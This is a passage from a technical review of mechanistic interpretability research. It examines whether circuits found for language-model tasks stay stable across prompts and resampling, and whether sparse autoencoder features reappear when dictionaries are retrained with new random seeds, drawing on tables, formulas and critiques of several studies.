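| Edges in use | Senators prompt | Teachers prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

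The circuit from the teachers prompt works fairly well on the senators prompt, but the reverse transfer fails. With the senators circuit, the model's output favours the wrong verb form on the teachers prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that the circuit pushes the output in the wrong direction, and they warn that steering a model through one circuit could therefore backfire on unfamiliar templates. But the circuit may simply have failed to carry the relevant information. If it had no effect, the output would stay at its value for the corrupted prompt, which Wu and colleagues do not report and which probably also favours the wrong form.

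The position of the word that changes may explain why the two prompts use different edges. In "The teachers the parent", it is the last word, so its number is already available where the model predicts the verb. In the senators prompt, attention has to bring that information forward from the start of the sentence. The successful transfer in one direction suggests that the mechanisms still share important parts.

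Results for single prompts also need care because of the way researchers score them. Faithfulness is usually the fraction of the model's behaviour that a circuit recovers:

(M with the circuit − M on the corrupted prompt) / (M with the full model − M on the corrupted prompt).

The ideal value is 1, and Wu and colleagues measure error as the distance from 1. If the full model changes M by only 0.01 and the circuit's result differs from the full model's by 0.2, the error is 20. For one prompt, the error was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and around 80 for a larger one. Wu and colleagues found that extreme errors mostly occur when the denominator is close to zero, so large differences in faithfulness between prompts can exaggerate how much a circuit's function varies.

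### Different mechanisms within one task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for different mechanisms within a task by testing whether circuits transfer between variants of the task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as the name task with three people instead of two. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise.

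Of the 136 pairs of variants tested across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. The 7 complete failures are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. The noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuits, so some borderline failures may reflect unstable circuit discovery.

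Edge overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits transferred. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two circuits can therefore share many edges and still differ in essential ones. Overlap and transfer were more clearly related in a task where Qwen2.5-7B had to recall which object was in a given box. The circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Edge overlap was between 0.60 and 0.76 for circuits at neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

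A single circuit can also contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task in equal parts and found one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as the separate circuits on their own tasks. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. High faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a dataset requires only one mechanism. The result also suggests how real differences between prompts could make circuits unstable under resampling. Each resample slightly changes the proportions of the prompt types, which can move the weaker edges of either mechanism across the threshold.

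The proposed solution is to group prompts by their edge scores and then find one circuit per group. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, 2026) also found that circuits for single prompts in the name task form distinct clusters. Heads in different clusters receive different signals, which correspond to different ways of identifying the right name. When the task was translated into other languages, the model reused many of the same components but often passed language-specific signals between them. Comparing edges alone could miss that difference, because the same edge can carry different information.

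Stability also depends on the size of the units. For each task, Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, made up of the top 10% of units. They measured how much of a typical prompt's circuit consists of units that appear in at least half of the task's circuits. The median was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

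Circuits made of heads and layers are stable partly because those components are useful for many tasks. Removing a task's EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing circuits for other tasks. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks. High agreement between circuits made of heads and layers is therefore weak evidence that they explain a particular behaviour. Comparing them with circuits for other tasks is a more demanding control than comparing them with random circuits.

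Wu and colleagues tested whether training a model so that most of its weights are zero makes it use one circuit for all templates. They used small models trained on computer code. In a task about closing quotation marks, the overlap between the circuits for different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But the overlap between tasks also rose, and two ordinary models had slightly more overlap between templates, at 0.37 and 0.38. Wu and colleagues found no strong evidence that sparse training merges the circuits.

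### Circuit stability and generalisation

Sun treats a circuit that changes with the kind of prompt as a sign that the model may generalise poorly. A model that has learned addition as a single procedure should use much the same circuit for short and long numbers. To test this, Sun divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun scored every edge in Gemma-2-2B, then compared subtasks by the rank correlation between their edge scores.

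Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produces about five families. Problems with a longer first number are in a different family from those with a longer second number. The model's accuracy also differs between these two kinds of problem, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points, even though reversing the operands doesn't change the correct answer. At a threshold of 0.4, all the subtasks belong to one family, so some edges probably matter for addition in general.

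Whether a circuit should stay stable across two groups of prompts depends on whether the correct procedure is the same for both. Sun compared logical expressions with and without parentheses in phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. If the only operator is "not", parentheses make no difference to the answer, yet the model's edge rankings changed and its accuracy fell by 40%. With "and" added, parentheses can change the answer, so the rankings should change. They did, and accuracy stayed fairly steady.

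These results link circuit stability to performance in a few cases, but they are limited evidence that stability can predict generalisation. Sun chose the subtasks by hand and compared circuits with accuracy on the same kinds of problems. A stronger test would use the circuits to predict accuracy on new subtasks before measuring it.

In a further experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were prompted to judge statements about sport. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made the edge rankings more similar across five random parts of the dataset. Because the dataset was divided at random, this experiment measures sampling variation rather than differences between subtasks. Reasoning may have made the models' processing more consistent, or the prompts may have become more alike.

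### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) guarantees that small changes to a dataset will not change which components belong to a circuit. The method deletes each prompt with probability p, finds a circuit from the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit if it appears in more than a chosen share τ of the runs, after an allowance for sampling error. If it is absent from more than τ of the runs, the method rules it out. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component stays out of the circuit.

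The guarantee works because deletion often removes the changed prompts. If someone changes r prompts, all of them disappear in a fraction pʳ of the runs, and those runs cannot be affected. The changes can therefore lower a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ keeps its majority as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ, so the number of changes covered is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

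With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one changed prompt can lower a share of 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. Two changed prompts could lower it to 31%, so the guarantee covers only one change.

A guarantee that covers more changes requires deleting more of the data. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes, which require deleting more than 98.8% of the prompts in each run. A bootstrap resample is equivalent to replacing about 37% of the prompts. Covering that many changes would leave each run with fewer than two prompts on average from which to find a circuit, whatever the size of the dataset. The guarantee is therefore much narrower than stability under resampling, although the circuits may be stable in practice well beyond it.

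The method produced smaller circuits. In GPT-2 small with EAP-IG, the certified circuit for the name task used 12.9% of edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary circuit, and both reached 100% accuracy. On the year task, the certified circuit used 1% of edges and the ordinary one used 4%. In image models, certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary ones when the search was repeated with different kinds of images.

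Redundancy could still make the method lose a function the circuit needs. If either of two edges can do the same job and each appears in half the runs, the method abstains on both. The accuracy on these tasks suggests this did not happen here, but it could in a more redundant circuit. The certificate also covers only changes to the dataset. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops guarantees over continuous ranges of inputs, but these address whether a circuit keeps working rather than whether a new search would find it again.

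### A reporting threshold of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. They say researchers whose circuits score lower should report this and add caveats about the structure. They describe the threshold as tentative and want the field to discuss what it should be. Of their own eight combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 small on the verb task passes, and its circuit probably has a single edge.

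A fixed threshold is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones. If two circuits of n edges differ in one edge, their index is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is below 0.8 when n is less than nine. Two circuits of 100 edges can differ in eleven and still score 0.80. Very large circuits also overlap more by chance, since two random circuits that each contain half the model's edges have an index of about 0.33. The threshold would be more informative if researchers also reported the circuit's size, its error and the overlap expected by chance.

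The paper lists several limits to its evidence. It tests only methods from the EAP family on three simple tasks, and it measures exact effects only in GPT-2 small. Instability alone does not prove that several circuits fit equally well, and the Jaccard index can miss a stable core because it gives every edge the same weight. Varying many settings at once for GPT-2 small on the year task produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any of them, and about half of those were in fewer than 10% of the circuits. The most common edge, from the MLP in the second-to-last layer to the output, was in 91.5%.

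## Dictionaries retrained with a new random seed

Supernodes and parcels are groups of features, and the studies that built them used features from existing public dictionaries. If a retrained dictionary contains different features, no grouping method can produce groups with the same members. The direct test is to retrain an SAE on the same activations from new random weights.

Two teams retrained SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open model, with new random seeds and drew opposite conclusions. Paulo and Belrose found that fewer than half of the features reappeared. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reported a mean similarity of about 0.8 and argued that consistency is attainable. Paulo and Belrose also judged ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty more stable than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues judged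 TopK more stable.

### Matching encoders and decoders

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the model's sixth MLP, using 8 billion tokens of the Pile. Every run received the same text in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights.

To compare two runs, they paired the features one to one with the Hungarian algorithm. Suppose feature A1 has a cosine of 0.90 with B1 and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Both are closest to B1, but only one can be paired with it. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this gives a higher total cosine (0.80 + 0.85) than the alternative (0.90 + 0.10). Such conflicts were rare. Most features were paired with their nearest neighbour, and using nearest neighbours throughout left the results essentially unchanged.

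Each feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on each set. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this definition, two runs shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Both numbers are the same in the 2025 preprint and the 2026 published version.

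The choice of 0.7 as the threshold has some basis in the data, because the similarities form two clusters. Features with the same partner in both matchings had an average similarity of 0.72, and the rest averaged 0.33.

### Features found in only one of nine runs

A feature missing from one run might appear in another, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs among the nine. On average, 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Across the nine runs, about 103,000 features appeared only once, more than three times the size of a single dictionary. The unmatched share fell as the number of runs grew, but the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If that trend continues beyond nine runs, some features will have no counterpart no matter how many more SAEs are trained.

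Many of these features are interpretable. A language model described each feature from 40 examples of its activity, then used the description to judge which of 200 new passages would activate it. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72. Features that recurred in more runs tended to score higher, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well. One of these, which responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague description about characters inside longer words. The authors picked this pair for its contrast, so it shows that such features exist but not how common they are.

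Some unmatched features may also have near matches. In Song and colleagues' dictionaries, two features with a cosine similarity below 0.58 both responded to the word "yellow", though most pairs in that range had different descriptions.

The share of features that reappear depends heavily on the training settings. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls as the dictionary gets wider or as k, the number of active features, increases, and that it rises with longer training. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of k in Pythia-70M, a smaller model in the same family. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 features at each value of k, and called a feature stable if both other runs contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own.

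| k | Features active often enough to assess | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% |

Inactive features partly explain the collapse at k = 256, but only about 16% of the active features were stable. Training length mattered just as much. At k = 64, Lim and colleagues counted the features that recurred in both other runs and those that recurred in neither. The recurring features made up 15% of the two groups combined after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. A percentage of shared features therefore applies to one training recipe, not to SAEs or the model in general.

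### The mean matched similarity

Song and colleagues summarise agreement with a single average, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with n decoder vectors each, it is

(1/n) Σ |cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)|,

where bᵢ is the partner that the Hungarian algorithm assigns to aᵢ. It ranges from 0 to 1. Unlike Paulo and Belrose's measure, it has no threshold and ignores the encoders. It also counts two opposite directions as a perfect match. This is questionable for an SAE whose activations can't be negative, because one feature then adds what the other subtracts.

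They trained seven types of SAE with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M's residual stream at layer 8, using 500 million tokens and three seeds. They repeated the comparison on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 features and two seeds. For each type, they tried six sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. The table shows five of the seven types. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns an activation threshold for each feature, and a gated SAE computes whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active.

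| Type of SAE | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Matched features with a high cosine similarity usually had similar meanings. In one comparison of two TopK runs on Pythia-160M, a language model described the features in a sample of matched pairs and rated how similar the descriptions were, from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

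The PW-MCC of 0.82 cannot be compared directly with the figure of 42% shared, because the first is a mean cosine and the second is a share of features. In the pair of runs that scored 0.82, 83% of matched features had a cosine above 0.58. Together with the mean, the published counts imply that between about 54% and 83% of matched features would pass a threshold of 0.7 on their decoders. Requiring the encoders to match too could only lower that percentage.

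The measure doesn't explain the whole gap. Paulo and Belrose's features fall into two groups, which average 0.72 and 0.33, and at least 42% of the features are in the higher group. Their overall mean is therefore between 0.49 and 0.72, still below 0.82. Their dictionaries also agreed less, probably because they were twice as wide and may have had a larger k. Training length can't be the reason, since they trained on 16 times as many tokens, which should have increased agreement.

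### When only one dictionary fits

Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem about when sparse data have a unique dictionary. It depends on the spark condition. A dictionary A meets this condition at sparsity k if two different combinations of at most k features never produce the same activation. In symbols, if f and f′ each have at most k nonzero entries, then

Af = Af′ only if f = f′.

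Equivalently, no set of 2k or fewer columns is linearly dependent. If six columns were dependent, for example, one activation could equal two different sums of three features, and the data would give no reason to prefer either sum.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the condition is enough for uniqueness if the data are rich enough. Let m be the number of features and C(m, k) the number of ways to choose k of them. There is a set of

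N = k × C(m, k)²

sparse combinations with the following property. If a dictionary that meets the spark condition turns these combinations into data, then any other dictionary of m features that reproduces the data exactly, with at most k features active at a time, has the same columns up to order and scale.

The smallest of Song and colleagues' synthetic experiments has 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. There are 560 possible sets of three features, so N = 3 × 560² = 940,800, or 1,680 data points for each set. The proof works by counting:

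1. Take the 1,680 points made from one set of three features. A rival dictionary also has only 560 sets of three, so at least three of these points must use the same set in the rival.
2. The construction makes any three of the 1,680 points linearly independent. They therefore span the whole three-dimensional space of the original set, and the rival's set must span the same space.
3. This holds for all 560 sets. Spaces that have one feature in common intersect along that feature's direction, so together they fix the direction of every column.

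The experiment used 50,000 data points, about a nineteenth of that number. This does not mean that uniqueness failed, because N is sufficient but not necessary. Hillar and Sommer also give a bound for randomly drawn data, (k + 1) × C(m, k)/β, where β is the allowed probability of failure. Here it equals 2,240/β, so 50,000 points are enough with a probability of at least 95.5%. (The bound assumes uniformly distributed coefficients, while Song and colleagues used Gaussian ones.)

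The dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M do not meet the conditions for the guarantee. With 16,384 features and k = 20, even the random bound requires more than 10⁶⁷ data points, while the dictionaries were trained on 500 million tokens. The bound also assumes that every combination of 20 features can occur, but most combinations of concepts never appear together in text.

More data would not close the other gaps. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, which SAEs trained on language models do not achieve. It also applies only to dictionaries that already fit the data, and does not imply that training will find one. Paulo and Belrose blame training, since an SAE can settle in a local optimum that reconstructs imperfectly. Song and colleagues accept that their scores on language models are empirical evidence and not an instance of the theorem. The theorem is also no argument against ReLU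 SAEs, because it doesn't cover a penalty that lets the number of active features vary.

### What the synthetic experiments add

In the 16-feature experiment, the TopK SAE recovered the true dictionary with a mean matched similarity of 0.97, while the ReLU SAE reached 0.63. The ReLU score may be close to chance, because in eight dimensions the best of 16 random directions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68 with a given vector, and one-to-one matching lowers this only somewhat. Chance agreement is far lower in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, so the ReLU score of 0.47 there reflects real overlap.

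Song and colleagues also gave the TopK SAE more or fewer features than the data contained. With 160 features for 80 true ones, each run recovered the true features well (0.95), but two runs agreed at only 0.77. The SAE had learned several good approximations of the same true feature, and which of them the algorithm paired varied between runs. With only 80 features for 800 true ones, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. Runs can therefore disagree because the SAE has too many features or too few, and when it has too many, disagreement is poor evidence that the features are wrong.

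Rare features are the least stable when dictionary capacity is limited. In synthetic data where some features were much more common than others, the SAE used a disproportionate share of its dictionary for the common ones. In the TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, similarity likewise rose with frequency. The average cosine was 0.51 for the 127 rarest pairs, 0.84 for the 10,013 pairs in the middle range, and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. Paulo and Belrose found the same general tendency, but a significant number of their unmatched features were active more often than features that all nine runs shared.

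### Two measures, two rankings

Ranking dictionaries by their mean cosine can give the opposite order from ranking them by how many cosines exceed a threshold. Suppose two methods are each used to train a ten-feature dictionary twice. The table lists the cosine for each matched pair of features.

| Method | Cosines of the ten pairs | Mean | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74, 0.72, 0.69, 0.69, 0.68, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66, 0.64, 0.63 | 0.68 | 20% |
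| B | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.20, 0.17, 0.15, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.56 | 50% |

Method A has the higher mean, but method B shares more features. Method A shifts every direction by roughly 45 degrees between runs, while method B recovers half the features almost exactly and loses the rest. A researcher who wants to reuse a labelled feature would prefer B, provided they know which half the feature is in. The percentage of shared features also depends on the threshold. At 0.6, method A would share all ten features, while B would still share five.

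In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, with and without an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. With the penalty, the mean similarity fell from 0.48 to 0.39, but the fraction of shared features by Paulo and Belrose's definition rose from 1.7% to 12.5%. The threshold doesn't explain this difference, because the share of features with a decoder cosine above 0.7 also fell, from 48% to 43%. The fraction rose because the encoders agreed more. Song and colleagues compare only decoders, so their method would have missed this.

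### Why the order of TopK and ReLU reverses

The choice of measure could reverse the order of TopK and ReLU, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width as Song and colleagues' and found 81% of ReLU features in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK at similar sparsity. ReLU stayed ahead at every threshold they tried. Width and threshold therefore can't explain the reversal by themselves. The layer is also an unlikely cause, since Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers.

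A better candidate explanation is how Song and colleagues chose their settings. Paulo and Belrose compared TopK and ReLU at matched sparsity, whereas Song and colleagues used the most consistent setting for each. For TopK on Pythia-160M, that was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. Overlap falls as k grows, so this choice favors TopK. For ReLU, the most consistent setting was the strongest penalty they tried. A stronger penalty might have raised consistency further, so 0.47 may not be the highest score ReLU can reach. On Gemma 2 2B, the best penalty was inside the range they tried, and ReLU still scored well below TopK.

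Dead features, which are never active, may matter even more. Training does little to make them converge, but they count towards the average. Song and colleagues found more dead or very rare features in the ReLU dictionaries than in the TopK ones. If half of the ReLU features on Pythia-160M were dead and matched with a cosine of 0.1, the other half would average 0.85, slightly above TopK. If a fifth were dead, the rest would average 0.57, and TopK would remain clearly ahead. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) report in *Aligned Training* that about a fifth of features are dead in standard ReLU dictionaries with 4,096 features, but the share could be larger in a wider dictionary with a strong penalty. Reporting PW-MCC separately for live features would show how much of the gap comes from dead ones.

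The studies also used different language models. Paulo and Belrose compared SAE types on GPT-2, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that Paulo and Belrose cite as evidence that ReLU features are stable, also used GPT-2. The results in favour of TopK come from Pythia and Gemma. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the earlier dictionaries agreed more partly because they were smaller. But those of Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 features, of which about 26,000 stayed alive, so they weren't much smaller than the 32,768-feature dictionaries that shared only 42%.

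In the published version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK is less stable because the function is discontinuous, which may make the local optima worse. A tiny change in an activation can swap one feature for another in the top k. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, TopK should also be less stable on Pythia and Gemma, unless other differences outweigh the effect. A fair test would be to train both types of dictionary on both models, at matched sparsity and with few dead features.

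### A pragmatic decomposition or a training problem

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features a model uses. On this view, a network's activations can be divided into concepts in many useful ways, as a map can be divided by climate or by language. The interpretable features that appear in only one run support this view, as does the fall in overlap as dictionaries grow. If larger dictionaries were approaching a single true list, one might expect them to overlap more.

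Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable, and that researchers can improve stability by choosing better methods. The large effects of k and training length are good evidence for the second point, as are two results for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable at k = 64, while fewer than 10% of features in Jedryszek and Crook's unpenalised dictionaries had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with another run. The model and layer were the same and the ranges of k overlapped, so most of the difference must come from other training choices, such as dictionary width or training length.

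Brzozowski and Chung propose changing the SAE itself so that every feature's encoder vector e and decoder vector d satisfy e · d = 1. If a single feature has to reconstruct an activation x = cd by itself, with no offsets, the reconstruction is (e · x)d = c(e · d)d, which equals x only if e · d = 1. Ordinary training doesn't constrain this product, and many features end up with a value near zero. Adding the constraint nearly eliminated dead features, improved reconstruction and raised the similarity between seeds for both ReLU and TopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. However, the main runs used only 50 million tokens, a length at which Lim and colleagues' dictionaries were still far from settled, so part of the gain may come from reaching sooner what ordinary training reaches later.

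Other improvements are smaller than they look. In Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty raised the fraction of live features that were shared from under 2% to about 35%, but at k = 40 it also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699. The number of shared features rose only from at most about 330 to about 600, so most of the change in the percentage came from the shrinking dictionary. The penalty could still be worthwhile because the surviving features are easier to reproduce, but Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones.

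Archetypal SAEs require each feature to be a weighted average of data points, and their inventors reported high agreement between seeds. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this agreement largely to the starting weights, which every run took from the same clustering of the data. Agreement between seeds is informative only if the runs start independently and the dictionary still reconstructs the activations well. Song and colleagues also warn that a consistent dictionary can misrepresent the model.

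If instability is mainly a training problem, better methods should bring independent runs close to full agreement without killing features or worsening reconstruction. If there are many equally good decompositions, agreement should level off while reconstruction continues to improve. The best TopK results on Pythia-160M are consistent with both readings, since most features return but at least a sixth have a cosine below 0.58. With current dictionaries, the absence of a feature from one run is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rule out a behaviour by listing all of a model's features, but a much smaller one for a researcher who can directly test the effects of a feature they have found.

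## What the features that fail to return are

A feature missing from a second dictionary may almost never appear, or it may usually appear and have been absent by chance. Two runs are too few to tell these cases apart, so Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time, and was trained on a billion tokens of web text. Every run used the same tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed.

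### How often a feature reappears

The authors took one run as the anchor and searched for each of its features in the other N = 95 runs. If a is the feature's decoder vector, its estimated reappearance probability is

p̂ = (1/N) × (number of other runs that contain a decoder vector b with cos(a, b) ≥ 0.7).

A feature counts as stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, which requires a match in at least 91 of the 95 runs, and as unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, which means a match in no more than four. With 95 runs, the standard error of p̂ is at most about 5 percentage points. It could reach 18 with the eight comparisons available in Paulo and Belrose's set of nine runs. The matching rule lets several features share a match, but one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same set of matched features, with a Jaccard index of 0.978.

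The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, so a typical run contained matches for about three quarters of another run's features. Paulo and Belrose reported only 42%, but they used wider dictionaries and also required the encoders to match. In the 96 runs, 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The remaining 38% must have an average reappearance probability of about 0.6 to produce the overall mean. A second table in the paper gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size, so the shares are uncertain by several percentage points.

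### What unstable features respond to

Unstable features tend to respond to the spelling of words. Typical automatic descriptions include 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words' and 'words starting with "El" or "el"'. Stable features more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, such as the phrase "so as to" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those of stable features. The word "phrase" appears in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Given only the description, GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on a balanced sample.

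To find out how much stable and unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly selected features of each kind to zero and rebuilt the activations from the rest. They measured explained variance, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. They also put the reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the model's next-token loss. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often (at 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%). At those rates, four unstable features account for about 1.6 times as many activations as one stable feature.

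Even so, removing the unstable features barely reduced explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Removing smaller sets of stable features did much more damage by both measures. The test could cover only a small part of the stable set because it removed four unstable features for every stable one. The dictionary has about 1,600 unstable features and 8,550 stable ones, so the unstable features run out after about 400 stable ones have been removed.

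This is good evidence that unstable features have little effect on average, but there could be exceptions. A feature that is active at one token in 550 could be decisive there without changing the overall loss much. Measuring the loss only at the tokens where each feature is active would reveal such cases.

### A control with an untrained model

Unstable features could be noise that happens to have a plausible description. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of its features could still score highly at predicting where a feature would be active. One likely reason is that even a random network passes on information about which token it received, so a feature can respond reliably to one word.

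Stability distinguished the two models much better. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the trained model kept a large share of stable features, while in the random model this share fell sharply and most features were unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore propose stability across seeds as "a practical faithfulness filter and null check". It is a useful check on a whole dictionary, but a weaker test of a single feature. A direction can return in every run because it is prominent in the activations, even if later layers don't use it. The filter would also discard any rare feature that matters in a few contexts.

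### The type of dictionary and the length of training

The share of unstable features depends strongly on how the dictionary enforces sparsity. All results in the table are for the same layer of GPT-2 and use 16,384 features. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of k.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
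| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Gerasimov and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. It is clearest within TopK, where raising k improves reconstruction and lowers stability, but it is weaker between dictionary types. JumpReLU explains as much variance as TopK with k = 80 and has a third as many unstable features. The ReLU dictionary explains nearly as much variance as TopK with k = 32 and has about a ninth as many unstable features. Both need more active features to reach these levels, so part of the trade-off for stability is a less sparse description.

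As TopK training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Ten times more training hardly reduced the remaining unstable features, so they are unlikely to be features that just needed more time. However, the plateau is specific to this recipe, since less than 1% of the ReLU dictionary's features were unstable after a billion tokens.

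The unstable share also depends on the base model and the layer. For TopK dictionaries of this size, it was 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3.1% at layer 10. In Gemma-2 2B, it fell from 4.2% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18.

### A shared subspace

If unstable features were pure noise, those from different runs would have nothing in common. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they tend to lie in the same part of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. Their first measure is effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses. It comes from the singular values of the matrix of decoder vectors, which record how strongly the set extends along each of a series of perpendicular directions. If qᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all,

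effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ).

A set of vectors that extends equally along m directions has an effective rank of m. In sets of equal size, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 500 out of a possible 768, and the stable ones about 620.

The paper then took the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features and measured how much of another run's unstable features lay along them. The share was nearly as large as for the first run's own features. On its own, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the subspace spanned by those directions is so large. A random 500-dimensional subspace contains 65% of the squared length of a typical vector in 768 dimensions.

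A second test is more convincing. The authors trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one run, then applied it to another. It scored almost as well on the new run as on the old one, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of around 0.7. If a tenth of features are unstable, labelling every feature as unstable would score only about 0.2. The classifier was not trained on the second run, and hardly any of the unstable features in that run match those it was trained on, so it must be using the region of space where unstable features lie.

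On this account, the runs find the same region of activation space but use different directions as its axes. Any grouping that depends on individual features would then change with the dictionary seed, even though the information available to the group stayed the same.

### Twenty features in a plane

To test whether this mechanism can produce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features point in general directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each data point is the sum of eight features. Across seeds, TopK dictionaries recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

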